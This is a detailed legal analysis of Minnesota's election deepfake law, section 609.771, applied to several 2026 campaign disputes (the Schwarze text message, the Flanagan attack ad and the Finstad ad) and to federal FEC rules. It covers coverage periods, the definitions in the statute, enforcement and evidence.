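The statute has no exception for labeled deepfakes, and an article on the Kansas Press Association's website, *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), lists Minnesota among three states that prohibit certain election deepfakes even when they carry an AI warning. The article is right about items that meet the statute's definition of a deepfake, but a label can keep an item from meeting it. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in February 2026 about videos that Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, had marked as parody, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of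 a state law, but they would probably find this one persuasive.

The wording of the label matters too. A viewer could take a picture labeled "AI-generated" for an illustration of a real meeting, while the label "parody" makes it clear that the event did not happen. A label can also fail because of where it appears. In *Kaelin v. Globe Communications* (1998), a tabloid declared on its front page that the police thought Kato Kaelin, a witness in the O.J. Simpson murder trial, "did it". It explained on page 17 that they suspected him of perjury. A federal appeals court let his libel suit go ahead because a reasonable reader might not have turned to that page. A disclaimer behind a link at the end of a text message seems at least as easy to miss.

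### Is standing beside someone "conduct"?

The picture contains no speech, so the case against the sender would depend on the word "conduct", which section 609.771 does not define. In the broad sense of behavior, conduct includes posing with somebody. The statute's definition of a deepfake also covers photographs, which can show only what people are doing at one instant.

The narrower reading is that conduct means doing something more than being present. The law would still cover many photographs, such as one of a candidate taking an envelope of cash or throwing a punch. The statute requires that the depicted individual "appears to be engaging in" speech or conduct, and people do not normally speak of engaging in standing. Olson leaned toward a narrow view of the Flanagan ad when he talked to Audacy, a radio company. He thought a radio ad with Flanagan's voice saying words she never said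 would be a deepfake, but he saw an animated version of a picture she had used in her own campaign differently. The text does not support a rule that only fake speech counts, but his instinct is probably common, and jurors might share it.

An older fake shows why the broad reading is attractive. In the 1950 Senate race in Maryland, opponents of Senator Millard Tydings joined two photographs so that he seemed to be listening closely to Earl Browder, a former leader of the American Communist Party. The caption called the picture a "composite", a word many readers could have missed or not understood. Tydings lost the election. He was doing nothing remarkable in the picture, so the damage came entirely from his appearing with Browder. The sender of the Schwarze message presumably hoped for the same effect.

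The requirement that the person "did not in fact engage in" the conduct is also hard to apply. Suppose Schwarze had once stood next to Haley at a fundraiser. The defense could argue that a fake picture of them standing together shows something he really did. A prosecutor would answer that the picture shows a specific meeting in a specific room, and that this meeting never happened. The statute does not specify how precisely to describe the conduct, and for a scene this ordinary, the level of detail could decide the case.

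A picture of two people clearly interacting, such as laughing together or posing with an arm around a shoulder, probably shows conduct. The case is weaker if they merely appear in the same frame. A collage of separate portraits with a visible border between them does not show the two doing anything together.

### Four versions of the message

Four hypothetical pictures may help illustrate this. In each example, Schwarze and Haley never met, and the sender's actions satisfy every other element of the crime.

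Suppose first that the text carries a pen-and-ink drawing of Schwarze, with a huge chin and tiny feet, clinging to Haley's arm. The drawing is not a deepfake, whether an artist or an AI system made it, because nobody takes a drawing for a record of an event. This would be true even if the words underneath falsely claimed that the meeting was real, because the belief would then come from the words.

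A glossy picture is harder to judge. Both faces are accurate, but the skin is too smooth, the light has no clear source, and the two stand side by side in front of a row of flags. Some viewers would immediately recognize the style of an image generator, while others would see an ordinary campaign photograph. Campaigns retouch those heavily too, and a phone's small screen would make the flaws harder to see. Experiments can measure how well people tell the difference. The picture also shows little conduct. Because a prosecutor has to convince every juror beyond a reasonable doubt, the case against a violation is slightly stronger here. If the legislators used "caricature" loosely, the real Schwarze picture may have looked something like this.

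If the picture were instead indistinguishable from a press photograph and showed the two shaking hands at what looked like a Haley rally, it would very likely meet the test. Both the scene and the image would be believable, and a handshake is an act by any ordinary definition. The sender could still call it satire, but a reasonable recipient would find nothing to laugh at, and the statute does not excuse a private joke.

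Finally, a label could take the same handshake outside the definition. The words "PARODY: this never happened" in large type across the middle almost certainly would. "AI-generated" in pale gray letters along the bottom edge might not, because many people would miss it on a phone and some who noticed it could still believe the meeting happened. Even a good label protects only the version that carries it. A recipient who crops it out and forwards the picture to other delegates is sending them an unlabeled handshake, knowing that it is fake.

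## When does the law apply during a campaign?

Section 609.771 applies during the 90 days before a "political party nominating convention" and once absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election. FOX 9 reported the Schwarze message about six weeks before Republican delegates voted, so the timing helps the case against the sender if the Republican convention counts as a nominating one. The law does not apply between those periods, and a super PAC ran a disputed television ad about Peggy Flanagan during such a gap in early June 2026.

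### The 2026 calendar

Delegates in Duluth took up the Senate race on May 29, so the 90-day covered period began on February 28. FOX 9 reported the message on April 16, almost seven weeks later, so the message would fall outside that period only if the sender sent it before February 28. The exact date of the convention makes little difference, because April 16 is less than 90 days before any day in May.

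The other dates depend on when absentee voting opens. A Minnesota Senate summary of a 2026 elections bill refers to absentee voting for the 46 days before the state primary. For the August 11 primary, that period begins on June 26. If the same interval applies before the November 3 general election, coverage resumed on September 18.

That leaves two gaps in the law's coverage, 27 days from May 30 to June 25 and 37 days from August 12 to September 17. In either gap, someone could have sent every voter in Minnesota a convincing deepfake of Schwarze or Flanagan without violating section 609.771.

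A court would probably hold that each period of coverage ends with its election, which would leave the August gap in place. A prosecutor might argue otherwise, because the law applies "after the start of the absentee voting period" and gives no end date. Read literally, the coverage that began on June 26 would have continued through the primary and beyond. But the period that opened before the 2024 elections would then still be running too, and the legislature would have had no reason to mention conventions.

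The convention rule is also unclear about the convention itself, because it covers the 90 days "before" one. Schwarze needed six ballots to win. A fake that reached delegates' phones between the third and fourth ballots might do more damage than one sent in April, but a defense lawyer could argue that it came during the convention, not before it. The absentee voting rule does cover election day, which comes after absentee voting starts.

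The original 2023 law had a simpler rule: it applied during the 90 days before "an election". The law did not define "election", but if the word included primaries, the 2026 periods would have begun on May 13 for the primary and August 5 for the general election. These periods overlap, so the law would have applied continuously from May 13 to November 3. It would have covered an ad shown in early June, but not the Schwarze message, which FOX 9 reported 117 days before the primary.

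The current rule applied on 185 days of the 2026 campaign, slightly more than the 175 days under the old rule. About half of those 185 days come from the convention period, so the change mostly moved protection from early summer to spring.

### The North Star Dawn advertisement

The gap mattered almost immediately. North Star Dawn, the super PAC supporting Angie Craig, ran an attack ad with a manipulated picture of Flanagan holding out her hand in front of a pile of money. Flanagan already had her party's endorsement when Selvig (2026) reported the dispute on June 4 in *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*.

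Flanagan accused the PAC of "using an AI deepfake", according to CBS News' *Peggy Flanagan slams ad for using "AI deepfake"*. Jerid Kurtz, a spokesman for the PAC, called her allegations baseless and said the group would "continue to follow every federal and state law". He did not say whether he meant that nobody had used AI, that the picture was not realistic enough to be a deepfake, or that the law did not apply that week. Each would have been a defense, though the first only a partial one, because the statute also covers fakes made by other technical means.

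Craig's campaign said that the ad was not its own, that she "does not support the use of A.I. in political ads", and that she had co-sponsored legislation to prohibit deepfakes. In the rest of the statement, which Selvig quoted, the campaign accused Flanagan of trying to distract voters from the "millions of corporate dollars" she had accepted as chair of the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association (DLGA). Kurtz made a similar accusation. The statement included no request for North Star Dawn to take the ad down.

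Reinbold (2026), one of Craig's constituents, called her response "tepid" in *Condemning Deepfakes in Political Ads* and published a letter he had written to her. He had followed her support for the Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images shared without consent, and expected more from her on political deepfakes.

FOX 9 reported that dozens of DFL legislators also condemned the use of AI-generated deepfakes in political advertising. Their protest is weaker evidence about the ad than their number suggests, because many of them probably had a favorite in the race. The Flanagan campaign's *State of the Race* (2026), a memo dated June 22, claimed that a majority of the party's state legislators supported Flanagan. The legislators' general condemnation of deepfakes also doesn't show that this ad met the statute's definition of one.

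The PAC had a fairly good argument on that point. Political analyst Blois Olson told WCCO Radio that "caricatures and manipulated images have been in political ads for decades" (Audacy, *Lt. Gov. and US Senate candidate Peggy Flanagan criticizing attack ad*, 2026). He found it hard to tell a deepfake from a caricature in this case, and he thought the accusation drew on people's fear of AI as much as on whether anyone had used it.

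Under the realism test, the ad would not be a deepfake if viewers took the heap of cash as a visual metaphor for corporate donations, even if Flanagan's face looked perfectly lifelike. Manjeet Rege, who directs an AI center at the University of St. Thomas, advised CBS News viewers to check the edges of the face and the hairline for signs of fakery. Those checks can help expose a fake interview, but they would not show whether viewers took the money literally. A prosecutor would have the best chance with a few seconds of footage in which Flanagan only reaches out her hand, if those seconds looked real by themselves.

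#### Did the law apply when the ad ran?

Much of the news coverage reported the 2023 law's 90-day rule, which the legislature had replaced two years earlier. Selvig and Audacy both said that Minnesota bans AI deepfakes in political ads "within 90 days of an election" and noted that the primary was 68 days away and the general election 152. A reader would naturally conclude that the ad fell within the period, as it would have under the 2023 law. In June, FOX 9 also described the law as applying within 90 days of an election, although it had correctly applied the convention rule to the Schwarze message in April. CBS News listed the current periods accurately but did not work out whether the ad fell within either one.

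The law probably did not apply to the ad. June 4 was outside the period the current law covers, because it came after the party endorsements and 22 days before absentee voting opened for the primary. The only uncertainty is when the ad first appeared. Reinbold, writing on June 5, placed it in "this past week", which could mean as early as the last days of May. Any broadcast before the relevant convention would have been inside the period, even if the public argument started later.

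The law could also have applied to the ad later if it stayed on the air. The timing requirement depends on when dissemination "takes place", and a television ad is disseminated again each time a station runs it. Broadcasts from June 26 onward would have met the requirement even though the first ones did not. It is less clear whether the law covers a video that someone uploads during a gap and leaves online. A prosecutor could argue that the uploader disseminates it for as long as people can watch it, and the defense could answer that the uploader acted only once, on a day when the law did not apply.

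No published account says when North Star Dawn stopped showing the picture, but the group kept advertising. MPR News' *In heated Minnesota Senate primary* found in mid-July that the group was airing hundreds of commercials a week and had spent $9.4 million. One of those ads attacked Flanagan over donations from tobacco and oil companies and a builder of immigration detention centers. In a federal spending report, North Star Dawn PAC (2026) listed another $200,000 television purchase naming Flanagan on July 24, which brought its total for the race to about $10.7 million.

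Flanagan's campaign told FOX 9 in June that it was considering legal options but did not say which. Olson had wondered whether the courts could keep up with "the speed of campaigning", but no lawsuit or prosecution over the image appears to have followed.

By July the candidates were arguing more about money than AI. At a press conference, Flanagan complained that five super PACs and other outside groups had spent more than $12 million, outspending her side by about ten to one. She had told the DLGA to return the corporate donations, while the association spent about $1.6 million on ads supporting her. Craig replied that she had "never called a press conference to cry about it", though outside groups had spent $50 million against her over five competitive races.

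### How the legislature chose the dates

Minnesota legislators considered several time periods in 2024, and only one of them would have covered the June ad. The first proposal, *SF 3550* (2024), covered the 30 days before a convention, primary or special election and the 90 days before a general election. A House version from early March, *HF 3625* (2024), covered the 90 days before each.

By late April, both chambers' bills tied some of the law's time periods to absentee voting, according to a side-by-side comparison by the Minnesota Legislature. Under the Senate bill, the law would apply for 30 days before a convention, during the absentee voting period before primaries and special elections, and for 90 days before a general election. Under the House bill, it would apply for 90 days before a convention and during the absentee voting period before any election. The negotiators' final amendment,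 time-stamped 9:14 p.m. on May 9, used the House's periods with slightly different wording.

The table applies each version to the 2026 calendar, on the assumption that each period ends on the day of the convention or election and that absentee voting opens 46 days before an election.

| Version | Dates covered in 2026 | Schwarze message, reported April 16 | Flanagan ad, reported June 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
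| 2023 law | May 13 to November 3 | Not covered | Covered |
| First draft, SF 3550 | April 29 to May 29; July 12 to November 3 | Not covered | Not covered |
| March House bill, HF 3625 | February 28 to November 3 | Covered | Covered |
| April Senate version | April 29 to May 29; June 26 to November 3 | Not covered | Not covered |
| April House version and current law | February 28 to May 29; June 26 to August 11; September 18 to November 3 | Covered | Not covered |

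Only the March bill would have covered both items. The House dropped that version within about seven weeks, and the reason is hard to find. Erickson and Stangl list the new periods in their summary of the finished law but don't explain them. *2024 Elections Policy Bill* (Gehring and Stangl 2024), a table that nonpartisan staff prepared for the negotiators on May 10, says only that the sections concern "deepfake" advertisements and proposes adopting the amendment.

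AM 1100 The Flag's *Minnesota bill amendment aims to place harsher penalties on non-consentual "Deepfake" political messaging* quoted the sponsor, Zack Stephenson, as saying that the need for aggressive action had been "illustrated pretty dramatically in our presidential election". He was referring to the fake Biden calls before the New Hampshire primary. Those calls are a good reason to protect primaries, but Minnesota's 2023 rule probably did that already. They do not explain why the legislature added conventions or roughly halved the period before an election when the law applies.

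Some reasons for the final wording are easy to guess. Delegates can do a great deal to decide a nomination in the spring, months before anyone votes, and a law that protected only elections would not have covered their decisions. Once absentee voting starts, a fake can affect a vote that the voter cannot easily take back. A shorter period also restricts less speech, and Senator Andrew Mathews had raised First Amendment concerns when KSTP covered the February hearing. Each reason would justify part of the wording, but none justifies leaving most of June uncovered. That gap looks like an accident of combining two rules that make sense separately.

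### Is an endorsing convention a "nominating convention"?

The argument that the law already applied when the Schwarze message was sent in April depends on the word "nominating". Minnesota's Republican convention only endorses a candidate, which is why Tafoya could lose the endorsement in Duluth and still become the nominee. If an endorsing convention does not count as a nominating one, the law did not apply to the Senate race until June 26, and the April message did not violate it, however realistic the picture was.

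The defense could point out that the words would still have some use under this reading. National party conventions formally nominate presidential candidates, and the statute's definition of a candidate includes people seeking federal office. Both early drafts listed the convention directly before a presidential primary, and Stephenson had a presidential race in mind when he promoted the bill.

Still, the broader reading is probably right. It would be strange for a state legislature to protect only conventions held every four years, usually in another state. KSTP described the early proposal as covering a "state party convention", and FOX 9 assumed in April 2026 that the law applied to the Republican gathering in May. Many people loosely say that a party "nominates" its candidate at a state convention. A judge might reasonably conclude that the legislators used the word the same way, although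 a criminal defendant would have a better claim than most people to a strict reading.

The statute also refers to "a" convention without saying whose. For the Schwarze message, the natural meaning is the Republican convention, since its delegates were deciding whether to endorse him. Read literally, the statute would let any party's convention open a 90-day period for every race in the state, because nothing in the text ties the convention to the candidate the fake attacks. If even a small party had met in late June, the law could then have covered the Flanagan ad. County and district conventions raise the same problem, and counting them would start the period earlier in the year. A court could avoid these results by reading into the statute a requirement that the convention be connected to the race.

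### Does a U.S. Senate race count as a "state" election?

After the conventions, the law applies before a presidential nomination primary or a "state or local primary or general election". The U.S. Senate is a federal office, so a defendant might argue that this wording excludes Senate elections. Elsewhere in section 609.771, the legislature used "state or local office" to exempt federal candidates from losing their nominations, which gives the argument some support.

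But there the words describe the office a candidate seeks, while here they describe the election. Minnesota holds its primaries for governor and U.S. senator on the same day, and its election laws call that event the state primary. For example, the recount rules reprinted in the April 2024 comparison cover close votes "in a state primary" for several kinds of office, including "a statewide federal office", such as a U.S. Senate seat. They use "state general election" in the same way. Minnesota holds its presidential primary separately, which is why the statute lists it by name.

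The drafting history supports the same reading. In the House's April version, the last item in a longer list was just "general election", with no mention of state or local. The Minnesota Legislature appears to have shortened that list in the final version without meaning to remove any races. It also kept federal candidates in the statute's definition of "candidate".

If the defense argument succeeded anyway, the law would protect a Senate candidate before a party convention but not in the weeks when people were voting. North Star Dawn could have shown its picture of Flanagan right up to the primary, and the law would not have covered an October ad in the 1st Congressional District, another federal race. It is hard to believe the legislature intended this.

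## Who can enforce the law, and what must they prove?

There are two ways to enforce section 609.771. A prosecutor can criminally charge someone who has already spread a deepfake. A government attorney, a depicted individual or an injured candidate can instead ask a civil court for an injunction, which is an order to stop. An injunction is useful only while a fake is circulating or about to circulate. Minnesota generally gives prosecutors three years to bring a criminal charge, so for a text message sent in April 2026, they would have until April 2029.

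### Bringing a criminal charge

Section 609.771 does not name a prosecutor, so Minnesota's usual rules apply. City attorneys handle most misdemeanors in the larger cities, while county attorneys handle more serious crimes. The attorney general mostly joins criminal cases when a county attorney or the governor asks. A first offense under the deepfake law is normally a misdemeanor, so a city attorney could be the one to decide whether to bring charges over the Schwarze message. Schwarze could report the message to the police, but he could not file the charge himself.

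The prosecutor would have to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. That could take subpoenas, a forensic expert and testimony from a former ambassador, even though the maximum sentence is only 90 days. Charging one side's operative in the middle of a campaign would also draw complaints of favoritism. A cautious prosecutor might wait until after the vote, when a charge could no longer help the victim.

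### Asking for an injunction

Minnesota law gives the right to seek an injunction to the attorney general, county and city attorneys, the depicted individual, and any candidate whom the deepfake injures or is likely to injure. If the picture of Schwarze and Haley meets the realism test, both are depicted individuals and either could sue alone. Schwarze could also sue as a candidate.

A candidate injured by a deepfake can sue even if they do not appear in it. If someone had sent delegates a fake recording before the convention of Donald Trump endorsing Tafoya, Schwarze could have sued because the recording would likely have cost him votes.

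The law does not list voters, political parties or the secretary of state among those who can sue. Raising the alarm about the Schwarze message did not by itself entitle the former state senator and the Lakeville council member to sue. They could only have urged Schwarze, Haley or a government attorney to act.

The defendant must be someone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law or "in the course of violating" it. A person who sent one message in April and had no plans to send another would not fit that description by June. The plaintiff has an easier burden than a prosecutor, because a civil case normally requires proof only that a claim is more likely true than not. But the plaintiff must prove the same elements, including those about the sender's state of mind.

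Under this section, a court can grant an injunction or other equitable relief, such as an order to take down a video, but it cannot award damages. A candidate seeking damages would have to sue on another ground, probably defamation.

### Tracing the sender

A campaign that texts thousands of people usually hires a texting company. Wireless carriers require organizations that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register, so investigators can trace the number on a recipient's phone to the texting company, then to the customer's account and whoever paid the bill. A Minnesota county attorney can subpoena subscriber records from phone companies during a criminal investigation.

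Schwarze would have a harder time getting the same records. He would have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to let him subpoena the phone company. The First Amendment protects anonymous political speech, and many courts want to see evidence of a valid claim before they help a plaintiff identify a speaker. Gathering that evidence and arguing about it take time.

Evidence of a message's source can also be misleading. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire in January 2024 displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who had nothing to do with them. Investigators still traced the calls to a Texas company in about two weeks, and political consultant Steve Kramer later admitted arranging them. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every state charge. His defense argued in part that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. The sender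 of the Schwarze message could make a similar argument about a convention that only endorses candidates.

Even a reliable phone record identifies an account rather than a person. The picture may have been ordered by a consultant, made by a designer, approved by a campaign manager and sent by an employee of the texting company. The prosecutor would have to show what each defendant did and knew.

### Showing that the picture is fabricated

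The best evidence would be the original file. A designer's computer might hold a version with Haley and Schwarze on separate layers, and an account with an image generator might hold the written instructions that produced the picture. Either would show who made the picture and how. But these records belong to the suspect or to a technology company, so a prosecutor would need a search warrant or a subpoena, and the suspect may have deleted them by then.

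Metadata is information stored in an image file, such as the camera model, the date and the editing software. Some cameras and AI tools also attach a signed record of how a picture was made, and software can check whether anyone has altered that record. But texting services often compress pictures and discard the metadata, screenshots do not carry it over, and anyone with basic software can rewrite unsigned metadata. The copies on delegates' phones might therefore reveal very little. Missing metadata does not make a picture suspicious, since most authentic pictures lose theirs the same way.

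Some AI companies also put an invisible watermark in the pixels themselves. Google's software can detect its version, SynthID, even after ordinary cropping and compression. A positive result would be strong evidence that a Google tool had worked on the picture, but it would not by itself show that the meeting was invented, because people use the same tools to brighten or sharpen real photographs. A negative result would show even less, since the sender could have used a generator that adds no watermark.

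Source photographs are often more persuasive to a jury, because jurors can compare two pictures without trusting an expert. In a 2024 advertisement in the race for Indiana governor, Mike Braun's campaign changed the signs that supporters of his opponent, Jennifer McCormick, were holding in a photograph of her rally. WFYI's *Republican Mike Braun to replace falsified image in attack ad* (2024) reported that Braun said he was replacing the picture. In Minnesota, a similarly altered photograph of a Democratic event in 2022 circulated on Facebook, but Attorney General Keith Ellison had posted the original on X, and nobody in its crowd was holding a sign.

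An investigator can look for a source with a reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online. If someone pasted Schwarze's head from his campaign website onto another man's body, the search might find both originals. It will not find a source for a scene that AI generated from scratch, because no single original exists. It can also miss a photograph that was never online.

The people in the picture can supply evidence too. In January 2026 the White House posted a manipulated image of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights attorney who had joined a protest at a church. She responded by releasing her own video of the arrest, according to *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026). Schwarze could not release a similar video, because his meeting with Haley never took place. He and Haley could testify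 that they had never posed together, and their calendars might support them. The defense would then look for any event that both had attended.

### Proving knowledge, consent and intent

A person who made or ordered the Schwarze picture could hardly deny knowing it was fabricated. An invoice for "Haley image" or a text asking a designer to make the pair look friendlier would probably be enough to prove that knowledge. The case would be harder against someone who received the finished picture and passed it on. The prosecutor would need evidence that this person had a warning or an obvious reason for doubt, such as a colleague asking whether the picture was real.

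The more convincing the picture is, the easier it is to prove that a reasonable person would believe it, but the harder it is to prove that the person who forwarded it knew it was fake. If the picture is crude, the sender can testify that it was obviously a cartoon. That testimony admits knowing that it was not a photograph, so the whole defense then rests on whether a reasonable person would have believed it. The legislators' opinion in April pointed toward that defense.

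A label that viewers cannot read does not protect the advertiser, and it is also evidence that the advertiser knew the scene was fake. During the 2016 campaign, for example, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee ran an advertisement with fabricated pictures of Representative David Jolly beside Donald Trump, and put the word "dramatization" in small type in a corner.

A candidate can also create evidence of knowledge by complaining. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) described candidates turning to lawyers over AI attack ads that fall. In western Wisconsin, the campaign of Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat challenging Representative Derrick Van Orden, sent him a cease-and-desist letter alleging that he was defaming her with fake videos (Lehr, 2026, *Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads*). Such a letter has no force by itself,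 but in a Minnesota case it would make it much harder for the recipients to claim ignorance about anything they sent afterward. The candidate must know where to send the letter, though, and Schwarze may not have known.

Lack of consent should be easy to prove in the April case, since Schwarze or Haley could testify to it. But the prosecutor would need their cooperation, and either might prefer not to discuss the picture in court.

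Intent would depend largely on what the message said. A delegate who forwarded the picture to friends with the comment "look at this ridiculous fake" would have a good defense, even though the delegate knew it was fabricated and sent it during the covered period.

### Can a court act before the vote?

In an emergency, a plaintiff can ask for a temporary restraining order under Minnesota's court rules. A judge may grant it within a day or two, and it lasts only until the judge can hold a hearing. After the hearing, the judge may issue a preliminary injunction (a "temporary injunction" in Minnesota's rules) for the rest of the case. The judge weighs factors including how likely the plaintiff is to win, the harm to each side and the public interest.

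Even this is slow compared with a text message. A texting company can reach every delegate in an afternoon, and most people look at a text soon after it arrives. By the time Schwarze had found a lawyer, signed a sworn statement and identified someone to sue, a court could only have stopped a second message. An injunction works better against a television ad or an online video, which may run for weeks.

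The challenge to the deepfake law itself shows how slowly courts can move. The plaintiffs sued in federal court in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction against enforcement. The trial judge ruled in January 2025, two months after the election.

Minnesota has a faster system for complaints under its campaign practices law. An administrative judge makes a first decision within days, and the process speeds up near an election. The legislature put the deepfake law in the criminal code, so a complaint about a deepfake goes through this system only if it also alleges a violation of the campaign law.

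Speed is not the only difficulty, because American courts are especially wary of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance. A leading case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), concerned a 1925 state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers as public nuisances. The Hennepin County attorney had used it against the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. The state could not silence the paper in advance, though the officials could still sue for libel after publication.

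The reason for this caution is that a judge at an emergency hearing has only a few sworn statements and perhaps a blurry screenshot, while a judge who has held a trial has heard both sides and knows whether the speech was unlawful. If the judge wrongly blocks a lawful message until after an election, no later ruling can restore the speaker's lost weeks. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court was particularly critical of one-sided hearings. It threw out a ten-day order against rallies by a white supremacist group because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group.

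Candidates can make the same argument in reverse, since a late correction cannot restore the votes they lost to a fake. Their best answer to the prior restraint objection is that an order against a deepfake can be very narrow. A judge could forbid the sender to use one picture of Schwarze and Haley but still let the sender tell every delegate about Schwarze's donation. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted a narrow order in *Advanced Training Systems v. Caswell Equipment* (1984), a business dispute, but that order covered statements already found defamatory at trial. A candidate with a convention six weeks away would be asking for an order before trial.

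Publicity is often quicker than legal action. The same week his ad began to air, Braun promised to replace its doctored rally picture. But publicity depends on the sponsor having a reputation to protect, so it doesn't work against someone who sends texts anonymously.

### The Finstad advertisement

The strongest facts for a case under section 609.771 in 2026 came from a U.S. House race. In October, Representative Brad Finstad, a Republican who represented southern Minnesota, ran a television ad with a picture of his DFL opponent, Jake Johnson, beside Governor Tim Walz. KTTC, a Rochester television station, reported on the dispute on October 9 and 13.

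Johnson's campaign said the picture was fake. Its website, Jake Johnson for Congress, cited reports by two other stations, KSTP and ABC 6 News, that the scene "never happened" and that the image "raises questions about AI". It also said that HuffPost had interviewed "the veteran and small business owner who was removed". That wording suggests that someone altered a real photograph of Walz with the veteran, putting Johnson in the veteran's place.

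Being associated with Walz was awkward for a Democrat in a competitive district. Walz had dropped his reelection campaign in January amid a scandal over fraud in state programs. Johnson, a high school math teacher, presented himself as an independent-minded problem solver, and his campaign promoted polls showing a near tie.

Republicans could point to a real connection between Johnson and Walz. *Jake Johnson Was Endorsed and Funded by Tim Walz* (Curtis, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, also accused Johnson in its headline of trying to run away from the governor. The Schwarze picture was likewise based on a real connection, since he had donated to Haley's campaign. In both cases, the attacker could have made the point in a sentence citing a public record.

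Complaints came from others besides Johnson's campaign. Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota 1st congressional district race*, reported for FOX 9 on October 23 that claims by both campaigns were drawing criticism. Section 609.771 covers a misleading claim about an opponent's record only if it comes with a deepfake.

Several things that would be hard to prove about the Schwarze message would have been easier to prove about this ad. Absentee voting for the general election had already started, so the ad ran within the period the law covers. Everyone knew whose ad it was. If HuffPost identified the right veteran, a prosecutor would have had a witness who could describe the original photograph, and jurors could have compared the two pictures.

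The main dispute would still have been over the realism test. A candidate standing beside a governor from his own party is believable, and a viewer seeing the image for a few seconds on television has little chance to inspect it. If the altered picture looked like a photograph, it probably met the test. The defense could argue, as it could for Schwarze and Haley, that standing next to someone is not "conduct".

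Whether someone knew the scene was false would depend on their role in the ad. A designer who replaced the veteran with Johnson would have known. A candidate or campaign manager who approved the finished ad might not have known, at least before the news reports. After those reports, anyone who chose to keep running the picture would have had difficulty claiming they didn't know.

Johnson could have sought an injunction as both a depicted individual and a candidate. Walz probably could have too, because the picture showed him posing with someone who was not there. The veteran could not, because someone edited out of a picture is no longer depicted in it. Johnson would have had to sue the Finstad campaign rather than the television stations, which are exempt when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's ad.

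He apparently did not sue, and it appears that no one complained to the authorities or filed criminal charges. His campaign's list of press releases runs through Election Day and includes items as minor as Johnson casting his ballot, but none announces legal action. A lawyer could still have sent a private letter, or someone could have quietly reported the matter to a prosecutor.

His reasons are not public, but timing may have been one, since the first KTTC report came only 25 days before the election. A lawsuit would have taken money and attention from the campaign, and each hearing would have given stations another reason to show Johnson beside Walz. The press had already called the picture false, which was much of what he could have hoped to get from a judge.

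### Has anyone faced a charge or an injunction?

It is unclear whether anyone has ever faced a criminal charge or an injunction under section 609.771. The disputes over Schwarze, Flanagan and Johnson are not known to have led to either, and they were prominent enough that a court case would probably have made the news. An earlier or more local case could be easier to miss.

Cases under Minnesota's deepfake law are hard to count because they can be filed in different county courthouses. A city attorney would file a misdemeanor charge in one county, and a school board candidate could seek an injunction in another. The state's sentencing commission publishes data on felonies, but a first offense under the law is not a felony. Decisions not to prosecute are even harder to track. A city attorney who looked into the Schwarze message and decided against a charge would not have had to announce it.

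## Do federal rules cover a text message in a Senate race?

Federal rules govern parts of a message like the one about Adam Schwarze, chiefly who paid for it and how it was sent. None clearly prohibits a fabricated picture. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in Senate races, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates calls, texts and broadcasting.

### Pretending to be another candidate

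The Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money, bans "fraudulent misrepresentation." The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) describes the ban's two parts. A federal candidate or their agent may not falsely claim to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. In addition, no one may falsely claim to speak for a candidate or party to raise money.

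If a rival campaign had texted delegates, "This is Adam Schwarze. I'm dropping out, please vote for someone else," it would have violated the first part, because the FEC interprets "damaging" to mean intended to suppress votes for the person impersonated. The same text from an independent super PAC would not violate the first part, which binds only candidates, their agents and organizations they control. The second part would apply to the super PAC only if the text asked for money.

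The actual message attacked Schwarze, and nothing suggests that the sender pretended to be him. A fake picture of him with Haley is a false claim about him, not a claim to speak on his behalf.

In July 2023, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen tried to close this gap by petitioning for a rule that would apply the ban to candidates who misrepresent their opponents through "deliberately false AI-generated content", unless the ad clearly disclosed that AI had made the content and that the events were not real. The idea makes some sense for a fake recording, because a campaign that invents an opponent's words is in a way speaking as the opponent, but it fits a silent picture less well.

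The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the petition. In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech urged the agency to deny it, arguing that the proposed rule would overreach. The commissioners declined to write the rule in September 2024. The FEC explained in its own *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) that the existing ban is "technology neutral", so it already covers fraud committed with AI, and that the agency would apply it case by case. The FEC made the same point in a separate interpretive rule, which listed forged signatures and physically altered documents as other ways to commit the fraud. By its own terms, the interpretive rule binds neither the FEC nor the public.

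Technology neutrality means that the fraud rule applies whether or not someone uses AI, but it doesn't widen the definition of the fraud. Whether a fake of an opponent counts as speaking "for" the opponent is as uncertain as it was before the petition. Public Citizen, in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, accused the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request". Two Democratic commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), were happier with the result, but in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* they called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and looked to Congress for more.

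Even the rule Public Citizen wanted might not have helped Schwarze. It would have applied to candidates and their agents, and the sender of the April message could have been an outside group or a private individual.

### A commission that could not vote

The FEC could not have acted on a complaint in 2026 anyway. The agency has six seats and needs four commissioners to approve enforcement or issue advisory opinions. It lost that quorum in April 2025, a year before the Schwarze message, and later shrank to two members, Lindenbaum and Broussard. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reported that two U.S. House members, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, had asked the agency for help with AI in July. Without a quorum, it could not adopt a rule in response.

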